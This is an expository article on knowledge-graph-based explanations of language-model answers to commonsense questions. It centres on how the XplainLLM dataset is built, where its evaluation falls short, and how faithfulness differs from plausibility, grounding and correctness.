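# Explaining language-model answers with knowledge graphs, and whether the explanations are faithful

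## Question answering, knowledge graphs and written explanations

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Some systems also give reasons drawn from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as concepts (nodes) connected by named relations (links). A language model then turns the retrieved facts into readable sentences. *XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects 24,204 such explanations for the answers of two language models. An explanation can be true, well sourced and persuasive but misdescribe how the system arrived at its answer.

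### Questions that need common sense

Much of the research uses multiple-choice questions, partly because a program can score them and partly because researchers can also ask why each of the other options was rejected. One question from a widely used set, CommonsenseQA, asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. The question comes with no passage, so anyone who answers "waterfall" has to know already that water drops from a waterfall and that the sunny day rules out rain.

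In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) used a knowledge graph called ConceptNet to help produce 12,247 such questions. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, report that it has over 21 million links among over 8 million nodes, with a core set of 36 relations. Each fact is a triple of a first concept, a relation and a second concept, such as (dog, HasA, tail), (car, UsedFor, driving) or (gambler, CapableOf, lose money), an example Talmor and colleagues cite. Most of the links come from the online dictionary Wiktionary. The everyday facts come largely from volunteers, through a project called Open Mind Common Sense and through games that collect common knowledge from players.

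A node in ConceptNet usually represents a word in all its senses. "Lead" is one node, so facts about the metal and facts about going first can both be attached to it. Speer and colleagues accepted this ambiguity because ordinary text is ambiguous too, which makes ambiguous words easy to extract from it. They also note that rarer words tend to connect through general relations such as Synonym and RelatedTo. A program that gathers the neighbours of a question's words can therefore pick up a neighbour of the wrong sense, or a concept whose link shows only that it is somehow related to the word.

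To make the river question, Talmor and colleagues took "river" and three concepts that ConceptNet links to it by the relation AtLocation, namely waterfall, bridge and valley. A paid online worker wrote one question for each of the three concepts, with that concept as the answer. The worker then added a fourth option from ConceptNet, also linked to "river" by AtLocation, and made up a fifth. This design keeps the questions from being too easy, but it also makes the answers harder to explain with the same graph. ConceptNet links "river" to at least four of the five options in the same way, so the triple that links it to "waterfall" cannot by itself show why "waterfall" is a better answer than "bridge". The workers also did not see the relation. One of them, given a pair linked by AtLocation, wrote a question about what audiences clap for, which depends on social convention rather than place.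 In 2018 people answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, and the best model answered 55.9% correctly.

OpenBookQA tests whether a system can combine a stated scientific fact with common knowledge. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modelled it on an open-book exam, with 5,957 four-option questions and a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, candy floss or a cotton hat. The book supplies the fact that metal conducts heat, and the reader has to add that steel is a metal. People score close to 92%. However, Mihaylov and colleagues checked 100 training questions by hand and found that 21% did not necessarily need the fact they were written from. For example, a question about the colour of clouds on a rainy day was based on the fact that clouds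 produce rain, which does not help answer it.

### How a system arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict words from the words around or before them. Further training can fit it to follow instructions, as *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) describes, or to do one particular task. The model can answer multiple-choice questions without writing anything. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) joined the question to each option in turn, trained a language model named BERT to score the combinations, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. This process produces no written reasons, so any written explanation of the answer has to come from a separate step.

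A graph neural network works on nodes and links instead of text. It holds a list of numbers for each node and updates that list by mixing in the numbers of the node's neighbours. Each round of mixing brings in information from one link further away.

Attention is a way of learning how much each item should count when several are combined. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network in which a small scoring function compares a node with each of its neighbours and with itself. The network turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, then uses them to compute the node's new numbers as a weighted sum. Suppose the weights for "river" are 0.6 for "waterfall", 0.3 for "bridge" and 0.1 for "river" itself. "Waterfall" then contributes most to the new numbers for "river". Because the weights must add up to one, each depends on the other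 scores in the neighbourhood, and a neighbour can get a large weight merely because the others scored lower. Modern language models apply attention to the words of a text in much the same way.

Veličković and colleagues thought that studying the learned weights might help people interpret the network, but claimed nothing more. *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) still describes the weights as a way to favour the more informative connections. "Informative" here means useful to the network for its task, and a connection may be useful in that sense without being a reason a person would accept.

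In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. For the spoon question, it might first write that steel is a metal, then that metals conduct heat, and then choose the spoon. Bilal and colleagues class the technique among those that make a model interpretable by design. This classification assumes that the written steps produced the answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches an external store of documents or knowledge-graph triples and adds what it finds to the language model's input, alongside the question, before the model writes its answer. Talmor and colleagues tried a forerunner of this in 2018, when they collected 100 Google search snippets for every answer option and gave them to a reading-comprehension model. According to Rajani and colleagues, the extra text did not improve accuracy.

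### The forms an explanation takes

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and found three main forms: highlights, free text and structured explanations. A highlight is a selection of words or sentences from the input. For example, if a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste more words on it, those two quoted words are a sufficient highlight because they are enough to show that the review is negative. They are not a comprehensive highlight, because the unmarked refusal to waste words also suggests a negative review.

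A free-text explanation is in the writer's own words and can include knowledge that the input lacks. This suits common-sense questions, which usually leave out the deciding fact. Structured explanations are also in natural language but follow a fixed pattern, often a chain of facts. For the spoon question, the chain could be "steel is a metal" followed by "metal conducts heat". A path of triples through a knowledge graph has the same structure.

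In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) argues that highlights are evidence rather than explanations, because they don't show how the evidence leads to the conclusion. The same objection applies to a bare list of concepts from a knowledge graph. If a system lists "water" and "falling" beside the answer "waterfall", the reader has to supply the connection.

### Explanations written by people

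Three datasets of human explanations come up again and again in this field. Two of them cover the questions of CommonsenseQA.

Rajani and colleagues collected the older of the two, Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E), through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. It has 8,560 explanations for the first version of CommonsenseQA, which had three options per question, and 10,962 for the later version, which had five. Each worker saw the question, the options and the correct answer, highlighted the words that justified that answer, and then wrote a short explanation. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, where the answer is "have fun", the worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

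Only one person explained each CoS-E question, and the checks required only that an explanation have at least four words and not simply copy the question or an option. Poor explanations got through. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that one incorrect explanation, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", appears with 529 different questions, probably the work of one annotator. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) gives an example of a CoS-E explanation that only joins the question to its answer, and *ACORN* (2024) calls the dataset notoriously uninformative to humans.

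ECQA, published in 2021, was a deliberate attempt to do better. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, hired a private firm whose annotators covered 10,962 questions. For each one they wrote facts in favour of the correct answer, facts against every other option, and a paragraph that combined the two. Asked where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the right choice is "air". The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA annotator explained that a frisbee is a plastic disc made to skim through the air, that it can be outside or in a park at any time, and that it ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play. The average ECQA paragraph runs to about 50 words, against 7 in CoS-E. Judges who compared the two on 100 questions preferred ECQA overall in 92% of cases. (Chen and colleagues list ECQA as a dataset without reasons against the other options,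 which is a mistake.)

The third dataset, e-SNLI, is far larger and covers a different task, in which a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 such pairs, with one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. Here too, the workers saw the correct label and highlighted the essential words before writing their explanations. In one example, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is that holding a stick requires hands. Camburu and colleagues replaced the 11% of explanations that followed an uninformative template. They then graded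 a sample of 1,000 and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for pairs in which the premise implies the hypothesis.

### Explaining an answer and explaining a model

In all three datasets, the writers started from the correct answer and explained why it was correct, without considering any model's answer. The CoS-E instructions make this slightly unclear because they asked workers why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, but the output shown was the correct option, and no system had predicted it. Aggarwal and colleagues write that one can explain either the answer a model gave or the known correct answer, regardless of any model. They chose the second for common-sense questions because they thought it might be more meaningful.

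The human explanation, that water falls from a waterfall and fills the cup, may well be a good one for a teacher or a student. If a model answers the river question with "bridge", that explanation is still just as good, but it doesn't help us understand the model. An explanation of the model has to account for "bridge". Perhaps the model relied on how often rivers and bridges occur together in text and gave the cup no weight. That would be a poor reason to choose "bridge", but if that is what happened, it is the right explanation of the model's answer.

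When the model answers correctly, the difference is harder to see, because a single sentence can explain both why the answer is right and why the model chose it. But a model may pick "waterfall" through mere word association, in which case a sentence about falling water would be true of rivers without explaining the model's choice. Rajani and colleagues made a related distinction in their own system. They trained one version to write its explanation before an answer was chosen, and another to write it afterwards, given the answer. They said the second version's text could not count as common-sense reasoning and called it rationalization.

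The two kinds of explanation differ clearly when the model's answer is wrong, but evaluations have sometimes left wrong answers out. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to label a pair of sentences and then explain its label. To grade the explanations, they took the first 100 test pairs and kept the 80 that the model had labelled correctly, reasoning that a wrong label could not have a correct explanation. That is true if a "correct" explanation is a sound argument for the true label, but if it is an accurate account of how the model reached its label, the 20 discarded pairs were as gradable as the rest.

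In one such case, another of their models chose a different label from the human annotators, who had decided that a premise about people standing and facing a camera implied that the people were posing for a picture. The model's explanation was that standing and facing a camera was not enough to conclude that. This fails as a defence of the annotators' label. It might accurately report why the model chose otherwise, or it might be a sentence that the model has learned to attach to labels of that sort, and a closer reading will not show which. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that discusses the same example, describes the plausibility of the generated explanations as reassuring but leaves open whether they give reliable clues to the model's decisions.

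An explanation can also contradict the decision it is meant to explain. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) compared two text classifiers and examined documents that both had misclassified. To explain their decisions, one classifier tended to select sentences that supported its mistake, while the other more often selected sentences that supported the correct class. A reader who knew the right answer would probably prefer the second set, though it doesn't explain the mistake. The second classifier may have given those sentences weight and still chosen the wrong class.

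Human explanations are not a safe standard either. Tan points out that people readily explain labels that are wrong, and he cites psychological research showing that people often report their own mental processes inaccurately. Agreement with a human explanation therefore measures how convincing an explanation is, and Wiegreffe and Marasović say researchers use it that way. Showing that an explanation is faithful, meaning accurate about what made the model give its answer, requires evidence from the model itself. Chen and colleagues mark both CoS-E and ECQA as unmatched to any model's reasoning, and they built XplainLLM to supply explanations that are matched.

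## How XplainLLM turns a model's answer into an explanation

XplainLLM explains answers from two language models, RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B. RoBERTa-large is a refinement of BERT that turns text into lists of numbers. Llama-3-8B generates text and has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model's knowledge is spread across its parameters in a form people cannot read. Chen and colleagues therefore join each model to a second network that works on named concepts from ConceptNet, and build their explanations from the concepts that receive the most attention in that network.

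Most of XplainLLM's design comes from the question-answering system in *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021). *LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a sister system that follows the same steps as XplainLLM. One example in that paper is a CommonsenseQA question about what a person is doing when they are sitting quietly and their eyes are moving. The options are "reading", "meditate", "fall asleep", "bunk" and "think". The system, with RoBERTa-large as its language model, correctly chose "reading".

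### From the question to a small graph

The system first finds the concepts in ConceptNet that the question and its options mention, and then collects the concepts around them, going up to two links out. Chen and colleagues search a version of ConceptNet with 799,273 nodes and 2,487,810 links, far smaller than the full graph. In the example, a UsedFor link connects "eyes" directly to "reading", and two links connect "quiet" to "reading" by way of "library". (Both connections appear in the output of PathReasoner, another system, which Chen and colleagues reproduce for comparison.)

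Such a search also picks up off-topic concepts, like "holiday" and "river bank" in an example from Yasunaga and colleagues. When they followed up to three links, they collected more than 400 nodes per question on average.

The language model then scores each concept for relevance. The LMExplainer formula is

$$s_v = f_{\text{prob}}(z_{\text{emb}}, v_{\text{emb}})$$

Here $v$ is a concept, $z$ is the text of the question and options, and the subscript "emb" marks the list of numbers that the language model uses to represent each. The function $f_{\text{prob}}$ takes both lists and returns a single relevance score, $s_v$. In XplainLLM, the language model encodes the concept's name together with the question and options, and a small network converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Yasunaga and colleagues used the probability that the language model gives to the concept's name alongside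 the question and an option. These scores estimate how well a concept fits the text. The system computes them before choosing an answer, so a high score cannot show that the concept affected the choice.

Finally, the system keeps the 200 highest-scoring concepts and the links among them. This limit may often remove nothing. In QA-GNN, which has the same limit, the graphs averaged 90 nodes for questions with ten or fewer mentioned concepts and 160 nodes for the others, so many graphs must have had fewer than 200 nodes before pruning and lost none. If XplainLLM's searches produce graphs of similar size, concepts with very low relevance scores will often remain because the graph is under the limit.

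### From the small graph to an answer

A graph attention network with five layers now works on the small graph. It holds 200 numbers for each concept and updates them once per layer. At each layer it computes an attention weight for every pair of neighbours:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a(h_{ki}, h_{kj}))}{\sum_{l \in N(i)} \exp(a(h_{ki}, h_{kl}))}$$

In this formula, $i$ is the concept whose numbers the network is about to update, $j$ is one of its neighbours, and $h_{ki}$ and $h_{kj}$ are their lists of numbers at layer $k$. The learned function $a$ scores the pair. $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $l$ stands for each of them in turn. The exponential function, $\exp$, and the division turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the full version, $a$ also receives the types of the two concepts, the relation between them and their relevance scores. The language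 model's initial relevance score for a concept can therefore influence how much attention the concept gets later.

The network then uses the weights to update the concept:

$$h_{k+1,i} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, W f_m(h_{kj}, u_i, r_{ij})\Big) + h_{ki}$$

The small network $f_m$ computes a message from the neighbour's numbers, the concept's type $u_i$ and the relation $r_{ij}$ between the concept and its neighbour. The type records whether the concept comes from the question, from an option or from elsewhere in ConceptNet. $W$ is a grid of learned numbers that transforms the message, and $\alpha_{ij}$ scales it. The network adds up the messages from all the neighbours and passes the sum through $\sigma$, a function that lets the network learn more than simple sums. The last term, $h_{ki}$, adds the concept's old numbers back in, so each layer adjusts those numbers instead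 of replacing them.

After the fifth layer, the system gives each option a probability:

$$P(a \mid q) \propto \exp(\text{MLP}(H^{LM}, h_K, \alpha_K))$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a$ is now an answer option, not the scoring function above. $H^{LM}$ is the list of numbers that the language model produces for the text. $K$ is the number of layers, so $h_K$ stands for the concepts' final numbers and $\alpha_K$ for the attention weights in the last layer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that turns these inputs into a single score. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the system applies the exponential function to every option's score and divides each result by the total. If "reading" scored 3, "think" scored 2 and the other three options scored 0, "reading" would get a probability of about 66%, "think" 24% and each of the others 3%.

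These scores can differ only if the input changes from one option to the next. Yasunaga and colleagues vary the input by pairing the question with each option and building a separate graph for each pair. Chen and colleagues write that they follow this construction, although their notation puts all the options in together. If they do build separate graphs, each answer depends on five graphs, and the attention weights in the graph for "reading" don't directly show why "think" scored lower.

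Chen and colleagues train the system by minimising its cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the correct option shrinks. Training adjusts both the language model and the graph network.

The system ranks concepts for the explanation using the last layer's attention. Each attention weight belongs to a pair of concepts, so the weights must first be converted into one number per concept. The LMExplainer algorithm does this with a function called RankNode, but gives no formula for it. The description of the first XplainLLM release also mentions attention-based pooling, a weighted combination of all the nodes. Pooling would supply one weight per concept, but the description does not connect it to the ranking. The highest-ranked concepts become the reason-elements. For the question about moving eyes, they are "quiet chattering mind", "not making sound", "mind focuses", "glasses for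 people with poor eyesight" and "war".

### Which model the explanation describes

The model explained in XplainLLM is a trained combination of a language model and a knowledge graph. The probability formula uses numbers from both, so the answer comes from neither part alone. Chen and colleagues present their explanations as accounts of how RoBERTa-large and Llama-3-8B reason, but in places their own materials describe the combined system. Their instructions to the explanation writer introduce "a LM augmented with a graph attention network", and a results table for the first release lists the system as a fine-tuned combination of knowledge graph and language model.

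The difference matters most when the language model would have answered differently by itself. In the LMExplainer experiments, RoBERTa-large answered 70.19% of the test questions correctly without the graph, and the combination answered 77.31% correctly, so the two must have given different answers to at least 7% of the questions. On those questions, an explanation of the combination's answer cannot explain RoBERTa-large's answer.

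Even when RoBERTa-large alone and the combination choose the same answer, the ranked concepts may not explain RoBERTa-large's choice. RoBERTa-large's numbers might put "reading" far ahead whatever is in the graph, in which case the ranked concepts describe a part of the system that hardly affected the result. Or its numbers might leave "reading" and "think" about level, so that the graph decides between them. The ranked concepts might then help explain the combination's choice, but not the choice of RoBERTa-large alone, which has no graph to use.

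The broader claim has some merit because the graph depends partly on the language model, whose relevance scores help determine which concepts stay. In QA-GNN, an extra node represents the question and answer option together. It starts with the language model's numerical representation of them and exchanges messages with the concept nodes. Chen and colleagues describe the graph in LMExplainer as a surrogate, a more transparent stand-in for the language model.

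A surrogate is informative about the original model only to the extent that the two behave alike. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs around a particular case, and researchers can then measure how closely the two agree. Chen and colleagues trained their combination on the correct answers from CommonsenseQA. This training doesn't reward the graph network for reproducing RoBERTa-large's choices, least of all its mistakes. The gain in accuracy is a sign that the combination behaves differently from the original. The training also changes the language model inside the combination, so its parameters differ from those of a RoBERTa-large trained on the task without a graph.

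The gap is even wider for Llama-3-8B. Most people use a model like this to generate text, but in XplainLLM a fine-tuned copy produces numbers that another network uses to score five answer options. Even a perfect account of that process would not explain what Llama-3-8B writes when a user asks it the same question.

To explain RoBERTa-large alone with this method, researchers would have to keep it fixed, train the graph network to predict its answers (right and wrong), and report how often the two agree on new questions. They would then need a perturbation test to check whether the ranked concepts affect RoBERTa-large's answers. None of this is necessary for someone who uses the two models together to answer questions, because the combination is then the right thing to explain. It would still be unclear whether attention identifies the concepts that influenced the combined model's answer.

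### From ranked concepts to sentences

So far the system has produced an answer and a list of concepts. A separate language model, the explanation writer, turns them into prose. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo for the first release and added GPT-4-turbo for the second.

The first prompt contains the question, the options, the combination's answer and the top-ranked reason-elements, with an instruction to explain the model's reasoning and briefly describe "why each reason-element supports" the chosen answer. The output is the why-choose text. The instruction assumes that every reason-element supported the answer, so a writer that follows it has to explain how "war" supports "reading", even if it doesn't.

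The writer also receives very little information about the explained model. It receives the order of the reason-elements but not their attention weights, so it cannot tell a concept that dominated from one that barely made the list. It receives neither the option probabilities nor the ConceptNet links. Without the links, any relation it describes between "glasses for people with poor eyesight" and "reading" is one it supplied itself. The relation may be true, and may even match a triple in the graph, but the text is not based on that triple.

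The second prompt asks for the why-not-choose text, which covers the rejected options. The writer is given the why-choose text and the remaining options, but no measurement of how the combination scored "think" or "meditate". The result is an argument against those options that is consistent with the why-choose text, and a capable language model could write a similar argument against almost any set of wrong answers.

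Chen and colleagues tested whether the explanation depends on which model writes it. They gave the question about moving eyes to Llama-2-70B, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo with the same instructions, then had GPT-4 rate how similar the explanations were. The ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 out of 1. GPT-4 listed the quiet posture and the use of glasses as common to the explanations, and the eye movement as common to two of the three pairs. The eye movement comes from the question and is not among the reason-elements. Some agreement was expected because all three models received the same question, answer and list of reason-elements. The similarity suggests that the explanations do not depend much on which model writes them, but all three could still be wrong about the model being explained.

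### What the dataset contains

Each entry in XplainLLM holds the question, the options, the correct answer, the explained model's answer and whether the two answers match. It also lists 50 reason-elements in order of attention, repeats the top-ranked ones separately, and gives the why-choose and why-not-choose texts. The second release added ratings from a judge model (the debugger-score) and a list of numbers that represents the question and its answer, for use in searches. The listed fields do not include the attention weights, the subgraph or the option probabilities, so someone with only the dataset can see which concepts ranked higher, but not by how much, and cannot trace the triples that connected them.

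The first release, in 2023, had 12,102 entries, all for RoBERTa-large. The second, in 2024, doubled that to 24,204 by adding explanations for Llama-3-8B. Both cover the same benchmark, which has 12,102 questions according to Yasunaga and colleagues. The average length of an explanation also increased, from 119 words to 181.

The entries follow CommonsenseQA's division into training, development and test questions, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the training questions. For the training entries, the model being explained had therefore already been trained on the correct answer. Its choice may partly reflect memorization of the question, which a list of related concepts would not reveal.

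People reviewed all the explanations and returned any with an inaccuracy or discrepancy to the explanation writer for another attempt. Chen and colleagues write that this guarantees clarity and relevance "aligned with human understanding". Reviewers can catch a text that names the wrong option or contradicts itself, but they cannot tell from the text whether a concept affected the answer. Revision also makes the explanation more acceptable to people without changing the model it explains. If the model chose "reading" for a strange reason, a reviewer who asks for a more sensible explanation makes the text more plausible and less faithful.

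### Stored explanations as examples for other models

Chen and colleagues also use XplainLLM to get explanations from models they did not attach to a graph, including commercial ones such as GPT-4, whose inner workings are not public. They do this through in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its input, without further training.

When a new question comes in, a model from the company Voyage AI turns the question and its options into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system compares this list with the stored one for every entry, using cosine similarity:

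$$F(e_{\text{new}}, e) = \frac{e_{\text{new}}^{\top} e}{\lVert e_{\text{new}} \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

Here $e_{\text{new}}$ is the embedding of the new question and $e$ is the embedding of a stored one. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where the length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

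The system takes the most similar entries, five in the main experiments. If an entry has explanations for more than one explained model, the system keeps the explanation with the highest debugger-score, weighted by the qualities the user cares about. It then places these explanations before the new question as examples, and the new model writes its own answer and explanation.

In one published example, the question is where a person would buy tickets at a ticket booth for games. Without the stored explanations, GPT-4-turbo chose "amusement park", which is wrong according to the dataset. With them, it chose the correct option, "fairgrounds", and listed five "reasoning elements" in support, including "entertainment_venues", "ticket_purchases" and "game_access". GPT-4-turbo must have made up this list in the style of the stored explanations, or copied parts of it from them, because the procedure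 for new questions doesn't search ConceptNet or run a graph attention network. The elements resemble the reason-elements in XplainLLM, even using underscores in place of spaces as ConceptNet does, but they aren't based on any measurement. In an ordinary XplainLLM entry, a reason-element is at least a concept that ranked highly in a network that took part in the answer.

### Where the accuracy gains come from

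Chen and colleagues report that their explanations help other models answer correctly. They tested this in two ways, but something simpler could account for the gain in each test.

In the 2023 test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo each question together with the why-choose explanation for that question. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.0%. The gain was 2.2 percentage points when GPT-3.5-turbo also reasoned step by step, and the same when it took a majority vote over five attempts. They see this as a transfer of decision-making knowledge from one model to another.

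But a why-choose explanation gives reasons for a particular option and usually names it. One published example ends with "the predicted option is 'enjoyable'". The combination that chose these options was right 77.3% of the time, so GPT-3.5-turbo could have reached about 77.3% by copying the named option and ignoring the reasons. With a single attempt and no step-by-step reasoning, it scored lower. A fairer test would have compared giving the model the full explanation with giving it only the chosen option. The paper also mentions a lead of up to 17 percentage points, but that is the lead of GPT-3.5-turbo with explanations and majority voting over GPT-NeoX, a weaker model without explanations.

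The 2024 test used the retrieval procedure on five models, with 20 questions that Chen and colleagues picked from XplainLLM itself as likely to bring out false statements. They report that accuracy improved for all five models, most for GPT-4-turbo, and give a performance gap of up to 20%. If the gap refers to accuracy, it comes to four questions. A question's own stored entry has a cosine similarity of 1 with the question, so the entry would come first in the search unless someone removed it. The paper does not mention removing it. If it stayed in, the test repeats the problem of 2023, because the model could read an argument for a specific option before answering.

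Another weakness of the comparison is that the models without XplainLLM seem to have received no examples. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of examples between two and five in a follow-up, the ratings of those models stayed exactly the same. If so, the experiment compares having both examples and explanations with having neither, and the examples alone may account for the gain.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) includes the missing condition. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B on six benchmarks, including ECQA, which uses the questions of CommonsenseQA. Each model saw six examples chosen at random from questions it had previously got wrong. The explanations came from people, the model under test, or one of two other language models, and all argued for the correct answer.

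| What the model received (ECQA) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 76.0% |
| Examples without explanations | 79.1% |
| Examples with explanations by the model under test | 75.3% |
| Examples with explanations by people | 77.3% |
| Examples with explanations by o3-mini | 78.0% |
| Examples with explanations by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% |

The examples alone raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Adding the best kind of explanation raised it by another 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between runs, and the other three kinds gave worse results than examples alone. So on questions like those in XplainLLM, a gain over a model given no examples is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

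Explanations improved accuracy much more on some other tasks, such as logical expressions, where it rose from 67.1% with plain examples to 91.6% with explanations written by o3-mini. Solving such an expression takes several steps, which an explanation can demonstrate. A common-sense question often depends on one missing fact, which the explanation of a different question is unlikely to supply.

Dhaini and colleagues did not test XplainLLM's explanations, which could help more or less than the ones they did test. Chen and colleagues choose examples by similarity, which may make them more useful than random ones. But XplainLLM's explanations support whatever answer the explained model chose, and in a sample of 100 test entries from the first release, 26 of those answers were wrong. In Dhaini and colleagues' tests, explanations that the tested models had written for their own wrong answers helped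 less on average than explanations written for the correct ones.

They also moved explanations from one question to another within the same benchmark. On ECQA, moving GPT-4o-mini's explanations lowered accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, so the models were making some use of the content. Moving human explanations hardly changed accuracy (it rose by 0.2 points), so the models seem to have got as much from a human explanation of the wrong question as from one of the right question.

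Even a real gain in accuracy would not show that the explanations are faithful. Dhaini and colleagues scored models' own explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness and used the scores to select examples. On ECQA, the most faithful explanations raised accuracy over a random selection by 1.2 points under one measure and 2.2 under the other. The least faithful ones lowered it by 15.5 points under the first measure, mostly because one model's accuracy collapsed, but raised it by 4.6 under the second, more than the most faithful ones did.

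## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what made the model give its answer. People easily confuse faithfulness with four other properties. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the reader, and *relevant* if a person would see how its meaning relates to the question and answer. It is *grounded* if an identified source, such as a triple or a passage, supports it. It is *correct* if what it states about the world is true.

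### How the five properties come apart

Suppose a model is given this invented question: "On Tuesday Ana bought some milk. Where should she put it to keep it fresh?" The options are fridge, cupboard, shelf, bathtub and garden. The model uses only one odd rule it learned in training. If a question about milk contains the word "Tuesday", it answers "fridge", and otherwise it answers "cupboard". Here it answers "fridge", which is right.

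One explanation, with a food-safety leaflet as its source, is that a fridge is cold and cold slows the bacteria that spoil milk. This is plausible, relevant, grounded and correct, but the model never used it. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" changes the model's answer to "cupboard", although the milk would spoil just as fast.

Another explanation is that milk belongs in the fridge on Tuesdays and in the cupboard on other days. This explanation is faithful, even though it is false, no source supports it, it would convince nobody, and the day of the week has nothing to do with where milk should be kept. Of the two explanations, it is the only one that would let Ana predict the model's wrong answer on Wednesday.

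The other four properties can also occur alone:

| Invented explanation for "fridge" | Its only property | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Three laboratories have confirmed this answer." | Plausible | It may persuade a reader, but no laboratory did so |
| "Cheese" | Relevant | Cheese comes from milk and goes in the fridge, but the word alone makes no claim |
| "The light in a fridge stays on when the door is shut." | Grounded | An old manual supports it, but it is false and beside the point |
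| "Seven is a prime number." | Correct | It is true, but it has nothing to do with milk |

A reason-element in XplainLLM is a concept, much like the bare word "cheese", so by itself it is neither true nor false. A list of reason-elements therefore cannot be correct until the explanation writer turns it into sentences.

A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible, relevant, grounded and correct without access to the model. Reading the explanation is enough to judge whether it is plausible and relevant. Judging whether it is grounded requires looking at the source, and judging whether it is correct requires some knowledge of the world.

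### Four uses of the word "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" in at least four senses. The first, described above, is true to the model. The second is true to the source, which is close to "grounded". *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, counts a summary as faithful if it is consistent with the document it summarises, and a translation as faithful if it is consistent with the original. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) tests for this with models trained on the e-SNLI task to check whether the source implies the generated text. A sentence about cold and bacteria can be true to the leaflet even if the model based its answer on the day of the week.

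A variant of the second sense applies to answers instead of explanations. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) calls a model semantically faithful if its answers reflect the meaning of a text, so that they change when an edit changes what the text implies.

In work on knowledge graphs, "faithful" can also mean that a chain of reasoning is a valid path in the graph, with every step matching a stored triple. In some evaluations, the word refers to a score given by a judge model, which is the same kind of rating as XplainLLM's debugger-score.

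*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that many researchers confuse the first two senses. From here on, "faithful" means true to the model unless otherwise specified.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's account

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

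They say a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also exclude tests that rely on the correct answers, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well.

They even exclude tests of whether explanations help people do a task. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model relied on.

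There was no agreed definition of a model's "reasoning process", so Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how researchers were testing faithfulness and found three assumptions behind the tests.

The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions is unfaithful, and so is an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's. The assumption is doubtful. One program can sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest item, and another by swapping neighbours. They always produce the same list, but an accurate explanation of how the first program works would be wrong about the second.

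The second assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Changing "Ana" to "Eva" in the milk question should therefore change neither the answer nor the explanation. This assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one pair of inputs that violates it is enough for a disproof, while a proof would need a very large number of pairs that satisfy it.

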